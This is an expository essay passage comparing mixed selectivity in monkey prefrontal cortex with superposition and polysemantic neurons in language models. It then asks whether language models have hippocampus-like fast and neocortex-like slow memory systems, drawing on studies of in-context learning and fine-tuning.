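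Typical examples from the two fields look rather different. In 2017, Chris Olah and colleagues described a neuron in a vision model that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Any one of these is enough to excite it. One prefrontal cell in a monkey needed several conditions to be met at once. It responded mostly to two particular objects, and only when they came second in a sequence, after a particular first object, during one of two memory tests.

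### Pure, linear and nonlinear mixing

Suppose a task has two variables, $a$ and $b$, and each is either 0 or 1. A cell then has four average firing rates, one for each combination, and one can always write them as

$$r = c_0 + c_a\,a + c_b\,b + c_{ab}\,ab.$$

A cell has pure selectivity if its rate depends on only one of the variables. It has linear mixed selectivity if $c_a$ and $c_b$ are both nonzero but $c_{ab}$ is zero, so that a change in $a$ has the same effect whatever $b$ is. It has nonlinear mixed selectivity if $c_{ab}$ is nonzero, so that the effect of one variable depends on the other.

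Miller and Fusi (2013) use a simple task to explain why only nonlinear mixing gives later cells something new. A monkey sees picture A or B, then picture A′ or B′, and has to respond to the related pairs, A with A′ and B with B′. Let $a$ be 1 if the first picture is A, and let $b$ be 1 if the second is B′. The monkey should respond when exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1, which is their exclusive-or.

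Now take a downstream cell that multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and fires if the total exceeds a threshold $\theta$. This is a linear readout. If its only inputs are a cell that codes $a$ and a cell that codes $b$, with weights $u$ and $v$, it has to satisfy

$$0\le\theta,\qquad u>\theta,\qquad v>\theta,\qquad u+v\le\theta.$$

The second and third conditions give $u+v>2\theta$. Since $\theta$ is not negative, $u+v$ is then also greater than $\theta$, which contradicts the fourth. No choice of weights works. Linear mixed cells don't help either, because they supply sums of $a$ and $b$ that the readout could already form for itself. But one extra cell that codes the product $ab$ solves the problem:

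| $a$ | $b$ | $ab$ | $a+b-2ab$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In Miller and Fusi's task, this extra cell distinguishes A′ from B′ only when the first picture was A.

There are 16 ways to sort the four combinations into "respond" and "don't respond". A linear readout can produce 14 of them from $a$ and $b$ alone, and all 16 when $ab$ is added. The gap widens quickly as variables are added. With four variables, a linear readout of pure cells can produce only 1,882 of 65,536 sortings.

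### Two monkeys and 24 conditions

In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues reported that prefrontal cells mix variables in this useful, nonlinear way. They analyzed recordings from 237 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. On each trial, the monkey saw one of four objects and then one of the remaining three, and had to remember both objects and their order. In some blocks of trials it then had to recognize a matching sequence, and in others it had to recall the sequence by looking at the two objects in the right order. With four possible first objects, three possible second objects and two kinds of test, there were 24 conditions.

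There are $2^{24}$ (about 16.8 million) ways to sort these conditions into two groups. Rigotti and colleagues then estimated how many of these sortings a linear readout could learn from the cells. They used the base-2 logarithm of that number to estimate the dimension of the population's activity, roughly the number of independent ways its patterns vary. During the delay after the second object, the estimate reached its maximum of 24, so in principle a single downstream cell could have learned any yes-or-no task on these conditions. A simulated population of pure cells with the same amount of noise stayed below 8 dimensions, or fewer than 256 sortings.

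The maximum applies to a larger population than the one recorded. Rigotti and colleagues made extra cells by relabeling the objects, so that a real cell's responses to objects A, B, C and D became an invented cell's responses to B, D, A and C. Shi and colleagues mention this enlargement when they summarize the result. It is reasonable if the objects are arbitrary, because a cortex with a cell that prefers one object probably has similar cells that prefer the others. Rigotti and colleagues also checked that it added no artificial dimensions. However, they had to treat cells from different sessions as if they had been recorded at the same time, which ignores any coordination between cells on a single trial.

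Most cells responded in many of the 24 conditions, and the most selective cells contributed little to the population's high dimension. This rules out the possibility that the high dimension came from cells that each responded to just one condition, which would also produce it.

Mixing also lets a population carry information that no single cell carries. Imagine that one cell fires for object C in the recall test and for object D in the recognition test, while a second cell fires for C in either test. Each cell's average rate over the two objects is the same in both tests. Yet the test can always be identified from the two cells together. In recall, both fire for C and neither fires for D. In recognition, only the second fires for C and only the first fires for D. Rigotti and colleagues produced a similar situation with real data by adding noise until no cell's average rate distinguished the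 two tests. A decoder could still identify the test from the population late in the trial.

In the recall test, the dimension of the neural activity was close to 12 on correct trials and significantly lower on error trials. This analysis covers the test's 12 conditions and the 121 cells with enough error trials. The recognition test produced too few errors to analyze. A decoder identified both objects equally well on correct and error trials, so the monkeys had not simply forgotten them. Subtracting the nonlinear part of each cell's response removed the difference in dimension, so the nonlinear mixing was weaker when the monkeys made mistakes. This is good evidence that mixing matters for behavior, but it is a correlation. A distraction, for instance, could both disturb the mixing and cause the error by another route.

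### What mixing costs

A downstream area may also need to know each stimulus separately, and for this purpose mixing can be harmful. Recordings from several visual areas show that when two objects appear together, a cell's response is often close to a weighted average of its responses to each object alone. Orhan and Ma (2014), in *Neural Population Coding of Multiple Stimuli*, worked out how accurately one could recover the two stimuli from such cells. Their simplest version has two cells and two stimuli, $s_1$ and $s_2$:

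$$r_1 = w s_1+(1-w)s_2+\varepsilon_1,\qquad r_2=(1-w)s_1+w s_2+\varepsilon_2.$$

If the noise terms are independent and each has variance $\sigma^2$, the best unbiased estimate of $s_1$ has variance

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{w^2+(1-w)^2}{(2w-1)^2}.$$

Without mixing ($w=1$), this is $\sigma^2$. It is about 1.9 times as large at $w=0.8$ and 13 times as large at $w=0.6$. At $w=0.5$, both cells carry the same sum, so no decoder can separate the stimuli.

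Orhan and Ma found the same pattern in simulated populations of thousands of cells. Going from no mixing to equal mixing did more damage than halving the strength of the cells' responses or doubling their noise. The damage was greater for similar stimuli and grew as the number of stimuli rose from two to six. They suggest that this is why attention works largely by selecting one stimulus over another.

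But mixing does no harm if the cells mix in complementary ways. Suppose one cell responds to $(s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and the other to $(s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. Each cell mixes the stimuli equally, yet adding or subtracting the two responses recovers each stimulus with the original variance $\sigma^2$. Orhan and Ma's averaging model excludes this solution because, in keeping with the recordings, it allows no negative weights. When they lifted the restriction, even random mixing did very well in large populations.

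These results don't contradict those of Rigotti and colleagues, who measured how well a readout could sort combinations. An exclusive-or readout requires information about whether the two pictures are related, but not about which pictures they were. According to Shi and colleagues, Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may suit such tasks, although they did not derive this benefit. The word "linear" also means different things in the two studies. Orhan and Ma call mixing linear when a cell adds up its *responses* to the two stimuli, and those responses can depend nonlinearly on each stimulus.

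### More features than dimensions

In interpretability research, the usual explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition. The simplest model of it starts with $d$ features, whose values form a list $f$, and a layer with only $m$ dimensions, where $m$ is smaller than $d$. The layer's activity is

$$h=Wf=\sum_{i=1}^{d} f_i\,w_i,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction that stands for feature $i$. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so some of the $d$ directions must overlap. A decoder that measures the activity along one direction then also picks up other features, and this is the interference. Shi and colleagues count a set of features as being in superposition only if their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover the value of each feature to some chosen accuracy.

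They show how this is possible with two features in one dimension. Let each feature be 1 with a small probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other, and let the layer consist of the single number $h=f_1-f_2$. A decoder that turns negative values into zero (a ReLU) can take the positive part of $h$ as its estimate of $f_1$ and the positive part of $-h$ as its estimate of $f_2$. It is exactly right when one feature is present and when neither is. It fails only when both are present, because they cancel out and $h$ is zero. The share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

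$$R^2=1-\frac{p}{1-p},$$

or about 89 percent if each feature is present one time in ten, and 99 percent if it is one time in a hundred. A linear decoder never recovers more than half, however rare the features are, because half of the variance of $h$ comes from the other feature.

Three features can similarly share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. A ReLU decoder again recovers any one of them perfectly when it occurs alone. If all three are equally strong at once, their directions add up to zero and the layer's activity is the same as when none is present, so superposition depends on such coincidences being rare.

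### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has plenty of room. The 45-degree rotation that mixed "plural" and "animal" in the residual stream shows how. Applied to two neurons that each carry one feature, it gives

$$n_1=\frac{f_1-f_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad n_2=\frac{f_1+f_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Both neurons now respond to both features. If the features are unrelated, an interpretability researcher would call both neurons polysemantic. But the features' directions are still at right angles, and each feature can be recovered exactly: $f_1=(n_1+n_2)/\sqrt2$ and $f_2=(n_2-n_1)/\sqrt2$. There are as many dimensions as features and no interference, so there is no superposition. Orhan and Ma's harmless pair of cells, one adding the stimuli and the other subtracting them, has the same code apart from a change of sign. Feedforward neurons have a privileged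 basis, so they can't be rotated this way after training, but training could still produce neurons that mix features.

Chance is another possible cause of polysemanticity. Shi and colleagues describe a mechanism that Lecomte and colleagues call incidental polysemanticity. Before training, a network's weights are random, so one neuron may happen to respond more strongly than any other to two unrelated features. Training can then strengthen both responses, and pressure toward sparse activity, or noise during training, can keep both features on that neuron. If each of 100 features settled on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, even though about 900 neurons would represent none of the features. Lecomte and colleagues established the mechanism in simplified models and also observed it in trained ones. Nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a language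 model comes from superposition and how much from causes like this.

Random connections may also be enough to produce mixed selectivity. In a reservoir network, the connections between units are random and fixed, and training changes only the output weights. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* reports that 99.9 percent of the units in such a network passed a common statistical test for mixed selectivity without being trained for it. Random connectivity is the most promising candidate for a shared cause, since brains and language models both start out with partly random connections. It is less clear how much of the initial randomness survives training.

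Some neurons may only look polysemantic because of how researchers measure them. For several datasets, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) compares the 30 percent of GPT-2's neurons that respond most strongly to each class of text. In a set of movie reviews, the favorable and unfavorable classes shared more than 60 percent of their top neurons. Two random selections would share about 30 percent by chance. Both kinds of review also discuss actors and plots, so many of the shared neurons may simply respond to reviews.

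There is a similar doubt about a neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about both rivers and money, because it may be responding to the word itself. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) identifies this as a problem for measures of superposition and notes that earlier studies had not checked whether the inputs that excite a neuron share a word form. Even a coherent pattern in the inputs that excite a neuron most is weak evidence, because Bolukbasi and colleagues, cited by Shi and colleagues, found such patterns about as often for random directions.

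### Where the two phenomena differ

Shi and colleagues compare mixed selectivity with superposition and conclude that the two theories make different assumptions about what is represented and how later stages read it.

| | Mixed selectivity | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| What the theory explains | How a population supports many decisions about a few variables | How a narrow layer carries more features than it has dimensions |
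| Feature statistics | Every variable has a value on every trial | Most features are absent from most inputs |
| Readout | Usually linear | Usually nonlinear, to suppress interference |
| What goes wrong | Noise, and difficulty in separating the original stimuli | Interference when several features occur together |

In the monkey experiment, the cortex had hundreds of cells to represent three variables. Mixed selectivity spread the 24 conditions out until a simple readout could separate any group of them from the rest. Superposition, by contrast, is a form of compression, and a language model would need it less if its layers were wider. Rigotti's measure of dimension can't show whether a population holds more features than it has cells.

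Sparse features are easy to confuse with sparse neural activity. Panzeri, Macke and colleagues (2015), in *Neural population coding*, point out that mixed selectivity is compatible with sparse activity and may even work best with it. They mean that few cells are active at a time, whereas the theory of superposition requires that few features are present at a time. If an experimenter always shows two objects, the features are not sparse, but activity in the cells still can be.

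Brains may also mix variables to compensate for unreliable cells. According to *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation*, mixed codes let such cells transmit information more reliably, whatever the task and without assuming a linear readout. The theory therefore predicts mixing throughout the brain, including in areas where no task calls for it. Transformers don't get this benefit because their units have no comparable noise.

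Nonlinear mixing in the neuroscientists' sense is useful in a language model. "Not happy" and "unhappy" are both negative, but "not unhappy" is mildly positive. Let $a$ be 1 if the word "not" is present and $b$ be 1 if the prefix "un-" is, with each 0 otherwise. The phrase is negative when exactly one of them is present, which is another exclusive-or. A weighted sum of $a$ and $b$ can't compute this without the product $ab$. A single feedforward neuron with the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ supplies that product, since it is 1 when both are present and 0 otherwise. A feedforward block has room for many such combinations, and the reason to expect them comes from the algebra of the exclusive-or rather than from recordings in monkeys.

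This neuron has nonlinear mixed selectivity for "not" and "un-", but it isn't polysemantic because it has one clear meaning, the double negative. A neuron that responds to animal faces and to car bodies is polysemantic, but it may just add the two responses together, in which case its mixing is linear and doesn't help compute an exclusive-or. To find out whether it does, a researcher would have to show it both at once and estimate $c_{ab}$. Neuroscientists do this routinely because they design tasks in which every combination occurs, but in ordinary text two unrelated features may hardly ever occur together. A neuron can therefore have either property without the other, so they are not the same thing.

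Both descriptions also depend on which variables the researcher chooses. The double-negative neuron counts as mixed if the variables are "not" and "un-", but as pure if the variable is "double negative". Vaccari and colleagues raise the same problem for the cortex, where a cell that codes an animal's position might count as pure for position or as mixed for two coordinates. They also warn that some cells may look pure only because nobody has tested them with enough variables.

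### Prefrontal coding changes with learning

Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, found that mixing in the prefrontal cortex can change as an animal learns, whereas the mixed-selectivity argument treats it as a fixed property. They recorded 376 prefrontal cells in two macaques, starting with the first session of a new task. The monkeys saw a blue or green stimulus and then a square or a diamond. Only blue with square and green with diamond were rewarded, so the rule was an exclusive-or. The monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a fixed point. On unrewarded trials, they gradually became more likely to look away early, which showed that they were learning the rule.

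At first, a linear decoder could read the color, the shape and the exclusive-or from the cells, much as one would expect from the results of Rigotti and colleagues. By the last of four learning stages, the decoder had become worse at reading color, shape and the width of the shape, which never affected the reward, but not the exclusive-or. Average decoding accuracy across all 35 ways of dividing the eight stimuli into two groups of four also fell. The direction along which activity varied most accounted for 47 percent of the total variation early on and 58 percent at the end.

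Individual cells' preferences changed in the same way. Early in training, cells seemed to respond to random mixtures of color, shape and their combination, and later they responded mainly to the combination. The researchers moved their electrodes between sessions, so they compared different samples of cells over time. In a second experiment with new stimuli, the population came to represent the old and new versions of the rule along a shared direction.

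Wójcik and colleagues also trained small artificial networks on the task and penalized them for high activity. These networks developed units that responded almost only to the exclusive-or, as the monkeys' cells tended to. The penalty represents the energy cost of firing, and a transformer normally has no such penalty. If energy drives the change in the cortex, a language model might keep its early mixture for much longer. But the researchers add that other conditions, such as noise or the choice of initial weights, could produce a similar result.

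Training alone can't explain why Rigotti and colleagues found such high dimensionality, because their monkeys had also learned their task. A likely reason for the difference is what each task required. A monkey that has to report two objects in order, in one of two ways, needs nearly every distinction among the 24 conditions, while a monkey waiting to see whether a reward will come needs only one. On this reading, the prefrontal cortex mixes many variables when it needs many combinations and drops those it doesn't need.

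Mixing also varies across the cortex. Vaccari and colleagues cite two studies in which prefrontal cells showed more nonlinear mixing than cells in the parietal cortex, an area farther back that helps guide movement. When one paralyzed patient imagined or attempted movements, separate groups of cells in the parietal cortex represented the hand and the shoulder. Within each group, the side of the body and whether the movement was imagined or attempted were mixed at random. The researchers called this "partially mixed" selectivity.

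*A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes mice that had to combine a remembered cue with a visible one to find a reward. Cells that encoded the exclusive-or of the two cues were spread across the back of the cortex, and their density varied gradually from area to area. Many of these cells responded to only one type of trial, and a fairly small number of them gave an accurate code. This is also nonlinear mixing, but of the orderly kind that Rigotti and colleagues had ruled out in their monkeys. Someone who reasoned from these mice to language models would expect neurons with narrow, easily described responses.

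Neuroscientists don't use the term consistently either. In *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation*, a unit of a trained network counts as mixed if it responds to both red and green, which are two values of one variable. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* defines mixed selectivity as a *population's* ability to encode independent sources of information at the same time, so a population of cells that each encode only one variable would meet the definition. *Evaluating theories of neural information integration during visual search* lists arbitrary mixing as one of four accounts of how cells combine information. The others are that cells encode quantities useful for a decision, such as the expected value of an action, that they switch roles when the context changes,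 and that some circuits specialize in computations that many tasks share.

### Which steps of the argument survive

Many prefrontal neurons have mixed selectivity, though the amount and kind of mixing depend on the task and the stage of learning. This is weaker evidence about language models than it seems. If nearly every unit in a randomly connected network passes the usual test for mixed selectivity, prefrontal neurons would probably pass it whether or not language models spread their concepts over many neurons. The result would then be almost no evidence that they do, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

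Mixed selectivity sometimes makes it necessary to look at many neurons to find a variable. For example, the decoder that identified the memory test after the averages had been equalized needed a population of neurons. But in a monkey that has learned an exclusive-or rule, a single cell can respond to the rule itself, while color and shape become hard to find anywhere. Which variables are spread across many neurons depends on what the animal has learned to use.

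These experiments are a poor fit for comparing language models and the prefrontal cortex as large networks that have learned many tasks, because the monkeys were trained on so few. One pair alternated between two tests of the same memory, and the other pair learned one rule. Wójcik and colleagues link the low-dimensional code to animals that keep working on a single task, so a system that constantly switches between tasks might need a more mixed code. Researchers could test this by training identical small networks, some on one task and others on many.

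Similarity between two networks doesn't imply that they use similar codes. A monkey's prefrontal cortex is the same large network of simple units in the first and last weeks of training, but it codes the same stimuli in two different ways. Being a large network of simple units therefore doesn't determine the code even within one animal, so it can't determine the code across a monkey and a transformer. A better argument would be based on what makes a network mix its variables, such as later stages needing many different combinations of them. Researchers can check for such a cause directly in feedforward neurons.

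The argument's conclusion may still be true. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small group of feedforward neurons reproduced the choice between "has" and "have". This result is better evidence than any monkey recording that a model spreads some of its work over many neurons, though it also shows that the spread can be limited.

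## Do language models have a fast and a slow memory system, as brains do?

The mixed-selectivity argument gave no reason why a network that learns many tasks should mix variables within single cells. The two-memories argument has a stronger basis because it starts from a theory of why the brain has a fast and a slow memory system. In *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) sought to explain why damage to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, disrupts recent memories but spares old ones. They proposed that an experience first changes synapses in the hippocampus. The hippocampus can later reinstate the experience in the neocortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, and each reinstatement slightly changes the synapses there. Old memories survive damage to the hippocampus because they depend on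 many of these small changes in the neocortex.

The explanation for this arrangement came from artificial networks, and the paper's subtitle refers to insights from the "successes and failures" of connectionist models. Those models were good at discovering structure shared by many items, but learning new items quickly could destroy what they had already learned, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. The theory thus began as an inference from networks to brains, which matters when someone cites it to support an inference from brains to networks.

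### Why fast learning overwrites old knowledge

The four-unit distributed code from earlier is enough to show the problem. Dogs turn on units A and B, cats turn on B and C, and trucks turn on A and D. Suppose an output unit has to signal whether a thing barks, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, by adding up the weights of the active units. When the output is wrong by an amount $e$, the network corrects it at once by sharing the correction equally among the $k$ active units. Any other item that has $m$ of those units in common with the new one then changes by

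$$e\,\frac{m}{k}.$$

Starting from weights of zero, the network learns about dogs, then cats, then trucks.

| After learning about | Weights (A, B, C, D) | Output for dog | Output for cat | Output for truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dogs | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| cats | 0.5, 0.25, −0.25, 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 |
| trucks | 0.25, 0.25, −0.25, −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

Learning the two new facts has erased half of the old one. The network can store all three, since the weights 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 give the right answer for each. It would reach these weights if it kept practicing the fact about dogs while it learned about cats and trucks. In the brain, replay provides this kind of mixed practice. The hippocampus reinstates stored experiences among new ones, so the neocortex can adjust its weights to suit both.

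Sparse codes reduce the damage in another way. If each item turns on $k$ of $n$ units at random, two items share $k^2/n$ units on average, so learning one changes the response to the other by a fraction $k/n$ of the error. With 1,000 units, that fraction is 50 percent when 500 are active and about 3 percent when 32 are. According to the theory, the hippocampus gives even two similar dogs distinct sparse codes, while the neocortex represents them similarly. The hippocampus can therefore store a new dog after one meeting without disturbing other memories, but what it learns about that dog transfers poorly to other dogs, so no single code can be best for both storing individual memories and generalizing from them.

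Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland revised the theory in *What Learning Systems Do Intelligent Agents Need?* (2016). They argued that the hippocampus can support some generalization by linking memories together, and that the neocortex can learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned. The second point is consistent with the arithmetic above, because the damage is proportional to the error $e$, which is small for a fact that the network already nearly predicts.

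### How sharply the two systems divide

Some modelling work has raised the question of whether the neocortex could store episodes by itself. Predictive coding networks are a model of the neocortex in which each layer predicts the activity of the layer below. Salvatori and colleagues found that these networks could recall 50 stored pictures when shown one eighth of each. In *Semantic and episodic memories in a predictive coding model of the neocortex*, Fontaine and Alexandre (2025) tested what happens as the number of pictures grows. Their network had 35 units in its middle layer and two in its top layer. After training on 64 handwritten 4s and 7s, it could fill in the bottom half of a training image from the top half. After training on 10,097 images, it still produced realistic digits but lost the details of the originals. For example, it sometimes added a bar across the middle, which many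 4s and 7s have but the originals did not.

Fontaine and Alexandre take this as support for complementary learning systems, because a neocortex sees far too much to memorize each episode. The experiment also shows that the division is a matter of degree. A network with overlapping codes can hold single episodes if it is large enough for their number, and 35 units is very few. The researchers leave wider networks to future work. Large language models can recite long passages from their training text, so their weights hold some specific items as well as general knowledge. However, the small network saw its 64 images repeatedly, so the experiment provides no evidence that it could have learned them from one exposure. According to the theory, learning that quickly requires a hippocampus.

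Neuroscientists also disagree about what ends up in the neocortex. According to the standard consolidation theory, memories of specific events move there. Multiple trace theory arose from findings that hippocampal damage had also impaired patients' old memories of such events. On that view, vivid recall always needs the hippocampus, and the memories that survive damage to it are closer to general knowledge. Someone who describes a language model's weights as its neocortex has to decide which theory's account of the neocortex the weights should match.

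### Four candidates for the fast system

Researchers have matched the theory to language models in several incompatible ways. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) model people as if each had a language model in the brain. They associate explicit norms, such as laws, with adaptation to the current context and with the hippocampus, and implicit norms, such as how far apart to stand in conversation, with long-term learning in the neocortex. On this mapping, the prompt plays the role of the hippocampus.

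Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, instead compare learning from the prompt to working memory in the prefrontal cortex, since both hold information in ongoing activity rather than in changed connections. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, compare the hippocampus to an external store of past experiences, from which a system retrieves relevant items and puts them back into its context.

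Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs*, propose a fourth mapping. The pretrained network is the neocortex, and each new episode gets its own low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that plays the part of an engram, the population of cells that holds one memory. If $W_0$ is a frozen weight matrix, the matrix with the adapter is

$$W=W_0+UV^{\mathsf T},$$

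where $U$ and $V$ have only $R$ columns each. For a square matrix with 4,000 rows, $W_0$ contains 16 million weights, but an adapter with $R=2$ contains 16,000. A gating circuit picks the adapter that best fits the current cue. Earlier work had found that language models can store a long stream of episodes this way with little forgetting, and Stepanyants and colleagues derive how much one adapter can hold. They find that the number of weights per stored association stays constant as an episode gets longer, whereas in classical recurrent models it grows with the length.

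Classical models of memory expand an input into a large, sparse pattern so that memories overlap less. An adapter does the opposite. It compresses the input into a few numbers, and different episodes stay separate because they have different weights. An adapter therefore has the same function as sparse coding in the hippocampus but uses a different mechanism.

To choose among these mappings, one can list what the theory asks of a fast system and check each candidate.

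| Candidate | Stores an item in one exposure | Leaves old weights alone | Lasts into later conversations | How the system finds the item again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Yes | No | Attention |
| External store | Yes | Yes | Yes | A search |
| Adapter | No, it needs training on the episode | Yes | Yes | A gate |

Working memory matches the prompt on everything in the table except capacity, which is much smaller. The external store meets these criteria best, but it is not part of the language model. Anyone who counts it as one of the two memory systems is therefore claiming only that a model combined with a database has two.

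Evidence from brain damage can't settle whether the prompt, the store or the adapters best match the hippocampus, because removing any of them would erase recent material and spare general knowledge, much as hippocampal damage does. Patients also tend to recall remote events better than recent ones. None of the three candidates would produce this pattern by default. Transfer from fast to slow memory is central to the theory, but nothing passes from any of the candidates into the model's original weights unless someone trains those weights further.

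### When a model behaves as if it had two systems

The study by Russin and colleagues, which Serre and Pavlick cited for its trade-off between flexibility and retention, supports the claim that a model's behavior shows the contrasts psychologists explain with two systems. But it counts against inferring from this behavior that the model contains two separable mechanisms.

The researchers built on experiments in which people learn to sort items into two categories. People learn better from examples shown in blocks, one category after the other, when a simple rule separates the categories, and from shuffled examples when no simple rule does. The effects are modest, at 0.47 and 0.33 standard deviations. Many psychologists explain them with two learning systems, one that tests rules and another that learns gradually.

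Russin and colleagues gave a transformer a similar task, with 64 items that varied on two features. A network that could learn only by changing its weights did better with shuffled examples, whether or not there was a simple rule. In the blocked condition, it forgot category A while learning category B. They then trained the network on many sorting problems until it could solve a new one from examples in its context. When they let this network use both kinds of learning, it reproduced both human effects. If there was a simple rule, it could work out the answers from the context, so it made few errors and its weights hardly changed. Without a simple rule, it made more errors, which changed the weights more, and the forgetting returned.

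The same mechanism produced the trade-off. The researchers made the network ignore each earlier example with some probability, to simulate a heavier load on working memory. The network then generalized worse from a few examples and learned more slowly. But its extra errors caused larger weight changes, so it did better on a later test with no examples in its context. People who learn under a heavier load also learn more slowly and remember more afterwards. *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks* reports a related similarity between people and transformers in how training data affect the balance between memory and inference.

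The match is less surprising because the researchers had trained the small network on problems with simple rules and blocked examples, and they confirmed that this training produced its preference for blocks. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 give more independent evidence, since nobody had trained them for the task. The task was to learn the locations of animals, where an animal's color determined one coordinate and its species determined the other. Among people who studied 9 of the 25 combinations, 47 of 58 worked out the rest when the examples came in blocks, compared with 36 of 60 when they were shuffled. Both models also generalized well and did better with blocks. But they learned only from the prompt, with fixed weights, so this test couldn't show the trade-off between the two kinds of learning.

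Russin and colleagues say that in-context and in-weights learning "are not separate learning systems". In their view, a single network with two ways of learning can produce contrasts that psychologists have taken as signs of separate systems. If so, similar contrasts in a language model aren't good evidence that it has separate systems either.

### Whether the model contains two mechanisms

A transformer has two learning mechanisms in one clear sense. In-context learning changes activations and in-weights learning changes weights, and a researcher can switch off the second while leaving the first intact. But both use the same attention heads and feedforward blocks, which process the prompt and also store what the model learned in training. A hippocampus, by contrast, has its own cells and synapses. Studies that trace facts to particular layers don't show that a model has separate fast and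 slow systems, because every prompt passes through those layers too.

The fast process, learning from a prompt, also depends on the slow one, because a network learns how to use its context during training. In the latent-learning experiments, Lampinen and colleagues removed the training examples that gave their models practice in using information from earlier in the same text. The model then answered only about 12 percent of one kind of test question and 6 percent of another, even with the right document in its prompt.

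In-context learning can also resemble the hippocampus in more detail, even though the model has no separate module for it. In *Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning*, Kolling, Vo and Toneva (2025) repeated pairs of tokens in the prompts of six language models and measured how similar each model's vectors for the two tokens became. Brain scans had shown that when people learn to associate two moderately similar pictures, the patterns for those pictures in part of the hippocampus become less alike. Very similar and very different pairs do not show this effect. The models showed the same effect, with the vectors for moderately similar tokens becoming less alike.

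The resemblance may have a simpler cause. Kolling and colleagues concentrated on the last layer, where the vector at each position mainly serves to predict the next token. In a prompt that alternates between two tokens, the vector for each has to predict the other. Learning the sequence could therefore push the two vectors apart for reasons unrelated to keeping memories distinct, though this explanation isn't established. Whatever the cause, the resemblance appears in models with no separate memory module, so it can't be evidence that they have one.

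### Learning from a prompt and learning in the weights

According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the brain learns specifics mainly in the hippocampus and general structure in the neocortex. If a language model's prompt corresponds to the hippocampus and its weights to the neocortex, what it learns in its weights should generalize better than what it learns from the prompt. In controlled comparisons, whether it does depends on what the model has to generalize.

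Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash new information either by fine-tuning, which means training the weights further, or by putting the same information in the prompt. One dataset described fictional celebrities. For some of them, the name always came before the description, and for the rest, separate examples gave both orders. In the test, the model saw descriptions of celebrities from the first group and had to choose each name from four options. With the dataset in its prompt, the model was nearly always right. After fine-tuning, it was almost always wrong, much worse than guessing, because it preferred names it had been trained to produce after a description.

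The prompt's advantage was smaller in other tests, such as when the model learned that "femp are more dangerous than glon" and had to judge the reverse. In a richer dataset about 110 categories of animals and objects, renamed with nonsense words, fine-tuning alone led to some correct reversals, which other facts in the dataset could support. For example, a model that learns that birds include eagles, and separately that eagles have wings, has more evidence that eagles are birds. The prompt still did better on reversals and two-step deductions, but hardly better on questions about categories for which training had given only one fact. Although a prompt doesn't overwrite weights, its contents can interfere with one another as it grows, so the researchers put only about an eighth of the documents from their largest datasets in the prompt.

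Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, got a different result with artificial languages. They wrote grammars that generate strings of symbols, and gave strings to 18 open models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters. They then tested whether each model assigned higher probability to valid strings than to strings with a single error, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, every model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 examples in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. Fine-tuning usually did better even with equal numbers of examples, though three models did nearly as well from the prompt. When the researchers changed some of the grammar's rules for the test, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the language most like the original.

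These results are compatible because the tests require different abilities. A language model can already reverse a statement, as long as the statement is available in its context. But it has to learn an unfamiliar grammar from the examples, and fine-tuning can go over them many times. Ghosh and colleagues also found that learning from the prompt was least effective when the language used tokens that were rare in the models' training data, while fine-tuning was more robust. In-context learning therefore seems to be flexible with familiar operations, and in-weights learning seems to be better at extracting new regularities.

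This division fits the theory only partly. In the theory, the neocortex does extract regularities from many examples. But the original version explained the hippocampus chiefly as a way to store new specifics without interference, whereas the advantage of the prompt is that the model can use a specific fact in a new way. The 2016 version fits better because it gives the hippocampus a part in generalization.

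### Whether a second memory would help

The latent-learning experiments test whether such flexible use is a reason to give models an additional memory. They are named after research in which rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze containing food and water and ignored both. When the rats were later hungry or thirsty, they went straight to the right place, so they had learned where the food and water were before they had any use for them. Hippocampal damage impaired this ability in some studies but not in others.

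Lampinen and colleagues argue that networks mostly fail to learn in this way from weight changes alone. In one of their four benchmarks, small transformers learned 4,096 codebooks, each of which translated 40 symbols into others. For some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in the encoding exercises. The trained model could encode those symbols when the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, it scored near zero on them, even though it could reproduce the definition.

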